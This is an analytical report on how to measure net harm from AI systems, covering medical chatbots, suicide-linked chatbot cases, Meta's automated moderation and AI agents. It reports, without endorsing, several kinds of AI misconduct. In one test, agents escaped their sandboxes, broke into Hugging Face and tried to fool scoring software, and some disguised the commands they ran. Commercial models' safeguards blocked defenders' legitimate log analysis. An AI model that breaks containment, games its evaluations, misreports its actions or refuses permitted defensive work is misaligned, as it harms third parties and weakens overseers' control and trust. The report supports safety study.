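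Doing nothing is a generous baseline, though, because these patients already had a doctor who had noticed a problem and was asking for help. The same researchers ran a better comparison, in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They could use GPT-5.4 for two cases, any resource they liked for two, and only conventional resources for the other two. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone, often because the physicians left out good suggestions the AI had made.

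These models appear to give more complete advice than generalist doctors on written cases. But the scoring rewards completeness, and the grading software often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without writing them down. The benchmark also measures potential harm in reconstructed cases, so it can't show how many patients would have been injured.

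Omissions rarely appear in incident reports, partly because people who get incomplete advice don't know what is missing. If they become seriously ill weeks later, the disease alone seems to explain it. Penda's reviewers could find omissions because they had a log of everything the AI had produced and started with patients who had come to harm.

The reporting rules exclude many of the rest. Suppose a chatbot fails to tell someone with a spreading infection to get urgent treatment. Editors of the AI Incident Database would leave the case out if the person would have stayed at home without the chatbot, because the harm would have happened anyway. But if the person would otherwise have called a doctor, the chatbot made them worse off. An editor working from a news story usually can't tell what the person would have done.

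A company judged by its incident count has a reason to make its chatbot say less. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark, measures the harm caused by omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, which means helping people make a risky activity less dangerous, GPT-5.2 scored 4 while four of the five other models scored 1. A single scenario proves little about a model overall, but an incident database would probably record nothing for any of the six models.

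Incident reports also leave out what people miss and an AI catches. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said AI Consult helped her recognise a possible heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect.

### When the public asks

Penda's clinicians could judge whether the AI's advice made sense, but most of the public can't. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on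 what they already knew.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | better (1.76 times the odds) | no significant difference |

Information was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

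This experiment compares chatbots with the sources people already use. It doesn't show how people would do with no advice, or with a doctor. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a San Francisco physician who also worked on NOHARM, concludes that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). That is sensible advice for anyone who can easily ask a clinician. For someone who can't, the experiment gives a reason to prefer a web search to a chatbot for naming a condition, but not for deciding where to go.

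*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that web searches can also do harm by highlighting unlikely but frightening diseases and making people more anxious. Web searches have also changed since Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024. Many search engines now put an AI summary above the results, so a control group today would be using AI too.

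The three models are long out of date, but a member of Bean's team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. In one such test, described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that doctors had classed as emergencies. In borderline cases its advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the prompt mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives an example from May 2026 in which ChatGPT-5.5 answered a dizzy user at length and put its most important questions at the very end.

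These findings make it unlikely that better models have entirely solved the problem. But they concern the chatbot's answers to written prompts, while Bean's main finding was about what people do with the answers. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with real users, offered to 5,960 American adults. Those who prepared for a medical appointment with a specially designed AI agent felt ready for it more often than those who used a plain chatbot. The trial can't show whether having a chatbot is better than not having one, because everyone in it had one.

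Surveys give some idea of what chatbots replace. Among Americans who had used AI for health in the previous month, 84% still saw a healthcare provider, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). But 14% said they had skipped a provider they would otherwise have seen because of what the AI told them. West Health estimates that this is 14 million people. That seems too high, because West Health also says 66 million adults have used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. In the same survey, 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier.

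Subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't give a net effect, because neither answer includes a medical outcome and the possible harms differ in severity. Skipping an appointment about a mild cold may do no harm, while delaying treatment for a heart attack can be fatal.

Some people use AI for health advice because they have trouble seeing a doctor. About a fifth of users told KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, that a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, and a similar share cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave that second reason. KFF also found that 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who asked about their mental health followed up with a professional. It didn't establish how many would have sought care if they hadn't used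 AI.

The invented example at the start of this section shows why the mix of users matters. If 14% of the people with emergencies used the chatbot instead of a doctor, the chatbot would cause more missed emergencies than it prevented unless at least a third would otherwise have had no advice. The real threshold could be very different, because the survey's 14% covers every kind of health question, and people may be much less willing to skip a doctor when they feel seriously ill.

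### Suicides linked to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports his family's allegation that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. A court in such a case has to decide whether the product contributed to one person's death and whether the company should have prevented it. It can decide both questions without knowing how chatbots affect suicide among other users.

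In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, according to IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. V2 Radio's *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide* reports that GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so applying the other 9% to the 1.2 million people would not give the number of failures a week.

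The 1.2 million figure measures exposure. It includes people whom ChatGPT may have persuaded to call a friend, people it may have left worse off and people it didn't affect, and nobody can tell how many are in each group. Nor has anyone measured what these people would have done without ChatGPT. Some might have called a crisis line or told a parent, and others might not have spoken to anyone.

The court cases can't fill this gap, because some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year. If chatbots raised or lowered that number by 1%, it would change by about 720 deaths. Families can sue over a death if they find disturbing messages, but a person talked out of suicide leaves no similar record.

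A randomised trial could in principle measure the net effect. Researchers would recruit adults who don't use chatbots, get their permission to follow their health records, and randomly choose half of them to receive free access to a chatbot and encouragement to use it. They would compare deaths and hospital treatment for self-harm in the two groups. But detecting a 10% change in suicides at the worldwide rate would require about 17 million people in each group for a year, even if everyone offered a chatbot used it and nobody else did. If the offer raised use by only 20 percentage points, the trial would need 25 times as many people.

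Non-fatal self-harm is more common, so it is easier to study. If 1% of high-risk people would normally need hospital treatment for it within a year, a trial with about 150,000 people in each group could detect a 10% change, again assuming full take-up. Researchers would have to find high-risk volunteers who weren't already using chatbots, and those people might differ from the heavy users in the court cases.

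A company could more easily test one version of its chatbot against another. When it develops a new response to signs of suicidal planning, such as offering to connect the user to a crisis counsellor, it could randomly choose which users get the new response first. Everyone else would keep the existing protections until they got it too. If users agreed to let the company follow their health records, it could learn which version leads to less self-harm. The test still wouldn't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot, although the company could at least ask users afterward where else they would have turned.

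Some of a company's obligations don't depend on any of these results. If its chatbot encourages a user who has described a plan to die, and the company could reasonably have prevented this, it has failed that user even if chatbots reduce suicides overall. A doctor accused of negligence can't answer by pointing to other patients who recovered. (Whether benefits to some people can ever justify harm to others is a separate moral question, which a later section takes up.)

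But evidence about the alternatives does affect what the company should do to meet its duty. Ending every conversation that mentions suicide might reduce the number of transcripts that end up in court. That could be the safest response for a user who would then call a crisis line, but it could be fatal for someone who has nobody else to talk to, and that death would probably never appear in an incident report.

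## Automated content moderation: errors, missed harm and displaced users

It is hard to know how people would fare without chatbots, partly because chatbots are not being withdrawn. Content moderation allows a partial comparison. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back the software that removed posts before anyone reported them, and it has since published figures on the results.

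Moderation software can remove a post that broke no rule, or miss a violation and leave the post up. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, concerns a missed violation. Meta had left up a deepfake of a local politician that the Board found to contain hate speech against refugees.

Moderation software typically scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule, then acts on posts above a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some wrongful removals but lets more violations through. Reducing both errors at once takes better software.

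### Mistakes and prevalence

Meta measures its mistakes by enforcement precision, the share of removed posts that broke a rule. Missed violations don't affect this figure, so software that removed only one post a year would have perfect precision if that removal was correct.

Prevalence is the share of content views that are of violating content. Meta estimates it by labelling a sample of what people saw. Its first published figures for bullying and harassment, covering the third quarter of 2021, were 14 to 15 of every 10,000 views on Facebook and 5 to 6 on Instagram, according to Reuters (2021).

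Prevalence is closer to a measure of total harm than a count of mistakes or removals is, because it includes posts the software missed and counts each post once per view. A post that the software deletes before anyone sees it doesn't count. The number of removals can rise either because the software has improved or because people are posting more abuse. But prevalence is a rate, so it can stay flat while total harm grows with use.

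Prevalence also does not account for severity, so a mild insult and a death threat each count once per view. A threat that only its target reads is one view among billions. Prevalence also leaves out wrongful removals and anything that happens off the platform, such as an assault that follows a threat. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes only bullying that reviewers can judge without a deeper understanding of the context, which probably excludes much of the bullying between people who know each other.

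In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY concluded that Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated, but it checked them only against Meta's own definitions.

### Meta's figures since January 2025

Meta announced its change under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". Its software would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but the company would rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta turned off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes.

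Meta had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Social Media Today pointed out that some of this reduction came from removing less content. Suppose 15 of every 100 removals are wrong. Halving the removals without improving precision leaves 7.5 mistakes, a 50% reduction. A 75% reduction allows only 3.75 mistakes in the remaining 50 removals, which requires a precision of 92.5%.

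Meta's later worldwide figures are close to that. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision that quarter above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% and 92% respectively. Meta's removals therefore seem to have become more accurate as well as rarer. However, a higher threshold tends to raise precision even if the software is no better, because the software then acts only on its highest-confidence cases.

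Prevalence moved in the other direction for violent and graphic content, a category that covers gory images rather than threats.

| Facebook | Violent and graphic content, share of views | Bullying and harassment, share of views |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | 0.07–0.08% |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | reported as higher |
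| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | reported as steady |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | reported as steady |

On these figures, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled in eighteen months, adding about 1.4 million views of violent content per billion views. On Instagram, prevalence rose from 0.09–0.10% at the end of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% by mid-2026.

The new policy does not explain the whole increase. Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025, and part of the rise in the first, to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It attributed the third-quarter rise largely to new training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples, and the 2026 rise to real-world events. The company also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in its 2026 reports, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Figures from before and after these changes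 are not strictly comparable.

Two smaller changes are better evidence of the software's effect. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook fell by about a fifth at the end of 2025, after Meta adjusted its automated detection. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to large language models that caught posts its older systems had missed. Overall precision didn't fall over that period, so this looks like better software rather than a trade of one kind of error for the other.

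Meta also changed its rules on hate speech. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that Meta's figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, because the new rules change what counts as a violation. Suppose people used to see 1,000 hateful posts a day that broke the rules, and now see 1,300 of the same sort. If the new rules permit 400 of those, the measured number of violating views falls to 900, even though people are seeing 30% more of what the old rules prohibited.

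Removals of hate speech on Facebook fell from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that an Australian royal commissioner asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation of the 79% drop, and he replied, "I truly don't know." Users may have posted less hate speech, the new rules may have permitted more of it, or Meta may have missed more. A count of removals is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

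### Abuse of politicians before and after the change

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, made the most detailed outside measurement. It used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before the change and the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

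| Comments aimed at the 100 politicians | Before | After | Growth in number | Growth as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 28% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 66% |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | over 30,000 | over 4.3 times | over 70% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | none |

The politicians received two and a half times as much bullying, but it still made up 0.7% of the comments they received. Much of the overall growth therefore came from greater exposure. Meta had also started recommending political posts more actively, which probably brought more people to these pages. The counts are the right measure of how much worse off the politicians were, but the shares are better evidence of what weaker enforcement did.

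Neither column isolates the effect of Meta's decision, because the study had no comparison group and a new president took office in the same month. Violent rhetoric against American officials was already growing. ISD, which researches extremism, found a median increase of 5% a month over several years, which compounds to about 34% in six months, far less than the fourfold rise in threats. The classification was only about 79% accurate. If a fifth of the flagged comments were therefore harmless, both totals are too high, but the growth estimate would be wrong only if the error rate had changed.

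Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. Both findings could be true, because comments aimed at 100 politicians make up a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Abuse of them could quadruple without noticeably raising a worldwide average.

Other groups reported larger effects with weaker evidence. The Anti-Defamation League found a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic harassment on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress, according to The Jerusalem Post, but it analysed only comments from 1 January to 7 April 2025, which left little time for a baseline. In a survey of 7,000 users, 92% felt less protected from harmful content, according to Particle.news' *Meta Policy Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Hate Speech and User Safety Fears*. Users could feel less protected because the cut in protection was widely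 publicised, even if they saw no more abuse than before.

The League also tested the reporting system that Meta now relies on. Instagram left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content that the League's researchers reported. The League chose and judged the posts itself, so Meta may have considered some of them permissible. But a system that depends on reports prevents little harm if reporting a post rarely gets it removed.

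The OECD's automated monitor logged the Congress study as an AI incident under the title *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026). The entry attributes the harm to weakened AI enforcement. In the accounting identity, this is displaced harm that returned after a company reduced its use of AI, so it would be wrong to count the entry as evidence against AI.

### Weighing removals against views

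Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform raises its thresholds. Wrongful removals fall by 5,000 a day, while views of violating posts rise by 300,000. If a wrongful removal does harm w and a violating view does harm v, the change in total harm is

300,000v − 5,000w

The change is an improvement only if w is more than 60 times v, meaning that one wrongful removal does more harm than 60 views of violating posts.

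Whether that is plausible depends on the mix of cases. If 1% of the extra views are threats read by their targets, and each of those does as much harm as 100 ordinary violating views, the threshold rises from 60 to about 119. If instead 50 of the 5,000 wrongful removals would have deleted a person's whole account, and each deletion does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary removals, the threshold falls to between 5 and 6.

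*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI has been deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only to more AI. Losing years of photographs or a shop's customer list this way is much more harmful than losing a comment.

Moderation mistakes can also harm the people moderation is meant to protect. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's admission of errors and noted reports that some of these errors had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Good told the Australian commission that Jewish users had their posts removed when they spoke out against antisemitism after the October 7 attacks. For these users, looser enforcement could mean both fewer wrongful removals and more abuse, and neither precision nor prevalence measures who gained or lost.

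### What people do after a deletion

The example above assumes that people post the same things whatever the software does. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, tested this with 412 million public comments by American Facebook users in the summer of 2022. They studied a classifier that scores comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment whose score passes one threshold, so that readers see it only if they choose to show all comments. If the score passes a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author.

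Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing them resembles a randomised trial. But the split isn't perfect, because user reports can lead Facebook to delete a comment below the threshold, and other systems can spare one above it. The researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

effect of a deletion = change in later behaviour at the threshold ÷ change in the chance of deletion at the threshold

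For example, if crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduces later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion prevents 0.12 violations.

Among people with no recent violations, a deletion led to 0.12 fewer violations over the next week, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. They also posted about 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks, the drop in violations had grown to 0.19, but the drop in commenting had shrunk to about 2 and could have been due to chance. People seem to have resumed commenting and followed the rules more often.

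Deletions also affected other people. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, a deletion led to 0.95 fewer later violations, against an average of 1.5, and most of that reduction remained when the researchers excluded the original commenter. Violations fell partly because these threads received about half as many further comments. The share of comments that broke the rules fell less, from about 5.4% to 3.8%. The researchers found no significant effect in longer threads.

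Hiding comments had no clear effect on anyone's behaviour. One possible reason is that only deletion comes with a warning, and many people don't know the rules. When Meta offered users a short course instead of a penalty for a first minor violation, nearly half of those who responded said they hadn't known the rule they broke.

These responses are the opposite of risk compensation because they add to the software's benefit instead of cancelling part of it. They also suggest a harm from Meta's later change that a count of missed posts would omit. If the 2022 result still held, every 1,000 first-time offenders whose borderline comments Meta stopped deleting would have committed about 190 more violations over the next four weeks. This estimate is rough because the result applies to one classifier at one threshold, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could compare deleting a comment only with hiding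 it, not with leaving it fully visible.

A later violation counted in the study only if Facebook hid or deleted it, so someone who learned to reword threats in ways the software didn't recognise would appear to have stopped making them.

### Coded language

Users have evaded moderation with slang and altered spellings since platforms first used lists of banned words. A 2016 study by Chancellor and colleagues, *#thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their hashtags, users adopted misspelled versions, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the misspelled tags attracted 15% to 30% more participation and had more content about self-harm than posts with the original tags.

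An evaluator who counted only the restricted hashtags would have concluded that the policy had worked. The altered tags may have attracted the most committed users, so the study doesn't prove that the restrictions made anyone worse. Modern classifiers are also harder to evade than a list of hashtags. But coded language can still bias estimates of prevalence, because a reviewer who doesn't know the code will label a harmful post as harmless. The post would then be missing from both the removals and the prevalence estimate, which is supposed to capture what removals miss.

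### Communities that moved to their own sites

Moderation can also lead users to leave a platform. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that moved from Reddit, a site of user-run forums, to websites their leaders had set up. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and society for their lack of sexual relationships, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Reddit's staff made these decisions, but automated enforcement could also drive people away.

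The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after. Daily posts fell by about 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community, and fewer newcomers joined either. Average posts per member rose because the keenest members were the ones who moved. Among 8,651 Trump supporters matched by username, the typical person posted a little over half as often as before, and the most active quarter cut their posting by about three quarters.

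The Trump community became more toxic after the move. A Google tool that scores text for abusiveness rated a larger share of its posts about favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, as severely toxic. That share rose by 42% immediately after the move, but the increase then began to shrink. The incel community showed no significant change. Even if toxicity had risen by 42% across all the Trump community's posts, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about 36%, because posting dropped to 45% of its earlier level (0.45 × 1.42 ≈ 0.64). The toxic share would have had to more than double to cancel the drop in posting.

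How successful the restriction looks depends on the system boundary. On Reddit, nearly all of the community's posting stopped. Across Reddit and the new website together, posting fell by about half and toxicity rose. The result might differ again if the boundary included other websites, private chats and offline violence, but this can't be determined from the study. A small group whose members talk only to each other exposes fewer strangers to abuse, but it could be more dangerous if a few members turn to violence.

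The same difficulty affects research on Twitter, which removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), McCabe and colleagues studied more than 500,000 active users. People who had followed the removed accounts shared less misinformation afterwards, and many other heavy sharers of misinformation left the site. The researchers couldn't say how much of the decline the removals caused, because the attack also changed what people were posting. A decline on Twitter also doesn't show what the people who left read and shared elsewhere.

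### Harm to human moderators

When software judges posts without human review, it spares moderators from seeing material that can cause them lasting harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, in assessments made public in 2024 as part of another lawsuit. People who join a lawsuit aren't a random sample, so these cases don't show how common the disorder is among moderators. But they are a reason to include harm to moderators in any estimate of net system harm. Prevalence omits this harm because it measures only what users see.

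Automation could still make the job worse for those who remain. Meta has used language models to remove posts from its review queues when it is highly confident they are harmless, which leaves reviewers with more of the posts likely to break the rules. It plans to rely less on human review over the next few years and to have its reviewers focus on the most sensitive and difficult cases.

Suppose 1,000 moderators each review 500 posts a day, of which 5% are disturbing, so each person sees 25 disturbing posts. Software then takes over the easiest 80% of the work, and 200 moderators remain. If 20% of the posts they receive are disturbing, each of them sees 100 a day. Moderators now see 20,000 disturbing posts a day in total, down from 25,000, and 800 people no longer see any, but the other 200 each see four times as many as before. If trauma rises steeply with exposure, the total harm to moderators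 could go up. Companies could prevent this by keeping more moderators and giving each of them fewer disturbing posts.

### What European data can show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. They must also send the European Commission a record of each decision to restrict a post, giving the reason and stating whether software was involved. The Commission publishes these records in a database, which researchers can use to see how much of a platform's enforcement is automated, which rules it enforces most and when its behaviour suddenly changes.

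The DSA Transparency Database can't show how prevalent harmful content is. It has records of the posts that platforms restricted but not of those they missed, and it doesn't count views. It also omits the posts themselves, so outsiders can't check whether a removal was correct. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million records from the database's first 100 days and found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data.

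Figures in the published reports can also mislead. In its August 2025 report on Facebook, Meta (2025) lists 94 orders from European authorities for information in cases of bullying or harassment. Meta (2024) lists 211, but that count includes orders about other Meta services, so the apparent drop of more than half may not reflect a real decline. Both counts depend on police priorities as well as on how much bullying there is.

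User reports are also hard to interpret. According to *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta made it simpler in November 2026 for people in the EU to flag illegal content. The number of reports may well rise as a result, even if the amount of illegal content stays the same or falls.

Prevalence by country would be more useful than any of these counts. Meta reported its early reductions in mistakes only for the United States. If enforcement changed sooner or further there than in Europe, researchers could compare how prevalence changed in the two places, provided that independent reviewers labelled samples of content from both by the rules in force before January 2025.

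## AI agents: harm with no human baseline

Driverless taxis and moderation software mostly do work that people did before. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, sometimes do things that nobody was doing. If an agent causes harm by doing something new, the displaced harm, B, is zero.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. To measure their full ability, it turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

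Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI (2026) had first reported that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

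The known damage was limited. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

In the accounting identity, A is this damage plus the time staff spent responding. C is probably slightly negative, because Hugging Face closed the holes and OpenAI told a software vendor about flaws its agents had found, which makes attacks by humans harder. On these figures, the net harm is small. The agents didn't replace any human hackers, so their break-ins are additional even if they happen at a much lower rate than break-ins by humans.

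The break-in matters mainly as evidence about what agents might do next, and a total of past harm leaves that out.

### Quiet records and near misses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents cause 100 small incidents a year, each costing $10,000, and have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion. The average harm is $101 million a year, and 99% of it comes from the disaster. But there is a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years, in which case the recorded harm would be $1 million a year, about a hundredth of the true average. By the rule of three, even ten years without a disaster, which is longer than any model stays in use, would rule out only rates above about one disaster every three years.

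Additional runs are weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than additional miles are for a robotaxi, because agents can share what they find. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent worked out how to get files from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using its method. Ten thousand uneventful runs might therefore show only that no agent has yet found a method worth sharing. Sharing also makes incidents hard to count, since a database could record the attack as one incident or as 700.

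A near miss can be much more informative than a period without one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's containment is weak, and that weak containment would lead to a serious near miss in half of all years, compared with one year in 100 for sound containment. A year without a near miss lowers the chance that containment is weak to about 5%, while a year with one raises it to about 85%.

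OpenAI had such warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The events of June and early July were the best available evidence that a break-in was coming, but they would have added almost nothing to a measure of total harm because they harmed nobody outside the company.

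The break-in is limited evidence about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI had disabled safeguards for the test, and it believes the monitoring on its commercial products would have caught the activity. Greenblatt reports that deceiving humans rarely seemed to be the agents' goal. However, in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran. These were small experiments aimed at the scoring software. If agents get better at this, a company's own logs may show nothing unusual even when its agents are misbehaving.

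METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. For harm of this kind, these records and investigations would be more useful than a better estimate of the total.

### Marginal risk

When a person uses AI to do harm, we can compare the harm with what the same person could have done without AI. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and works through two examples.

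| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down |
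| Evidence of added risk | No known successful misuse | Much easier for non-experts, with real victims |
| Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use the models too | Nobody can recall the models, but platforms can restrict distribution |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

The paper rates the marginal risk as low for software flaws and considerable for fake images. It also applies the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six incomplete, often because they had not established how much risk already existed.

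The baseline can itself include AI. A company deciding whether to release a model openly can compare open release with offering the model only through its own website, where it can block abusive users. But people can sometimes get around these controls, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe.

The paper acknowledges that its framework cannot weigh benefits against risks. The framework also covers only known kinds of threat, and it starts with a person who intends harm. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the framework would have been hard to apply even at the first step.

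Researchers can test part of the framework through uplift studies, in which they ask people to plan a dangerous task using the internet and randomly give some of them an AI model as well. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. Both tested models that are long out of date. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack, in which case even clearly better plans might not lead to many more successful attacks.

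Very rare successes are also nearly impossible to study this way. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. With 100 people in each group, there is about a 74% chance that nobody in the study would succeed. Researchers therefore have to score intermediate steps, such as how accurate a plan is, and judge how much those steps matter.

### Many small additions

Some AI companies' safety policies take a form of marginal risk into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to publicly announce the adjustment and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic itself would add little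 to the risk.

This makes some sense for misuse. Attackers can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one company's strict rules may stop few of them while obstructing legitimate users. For example, during the break-in, Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead.

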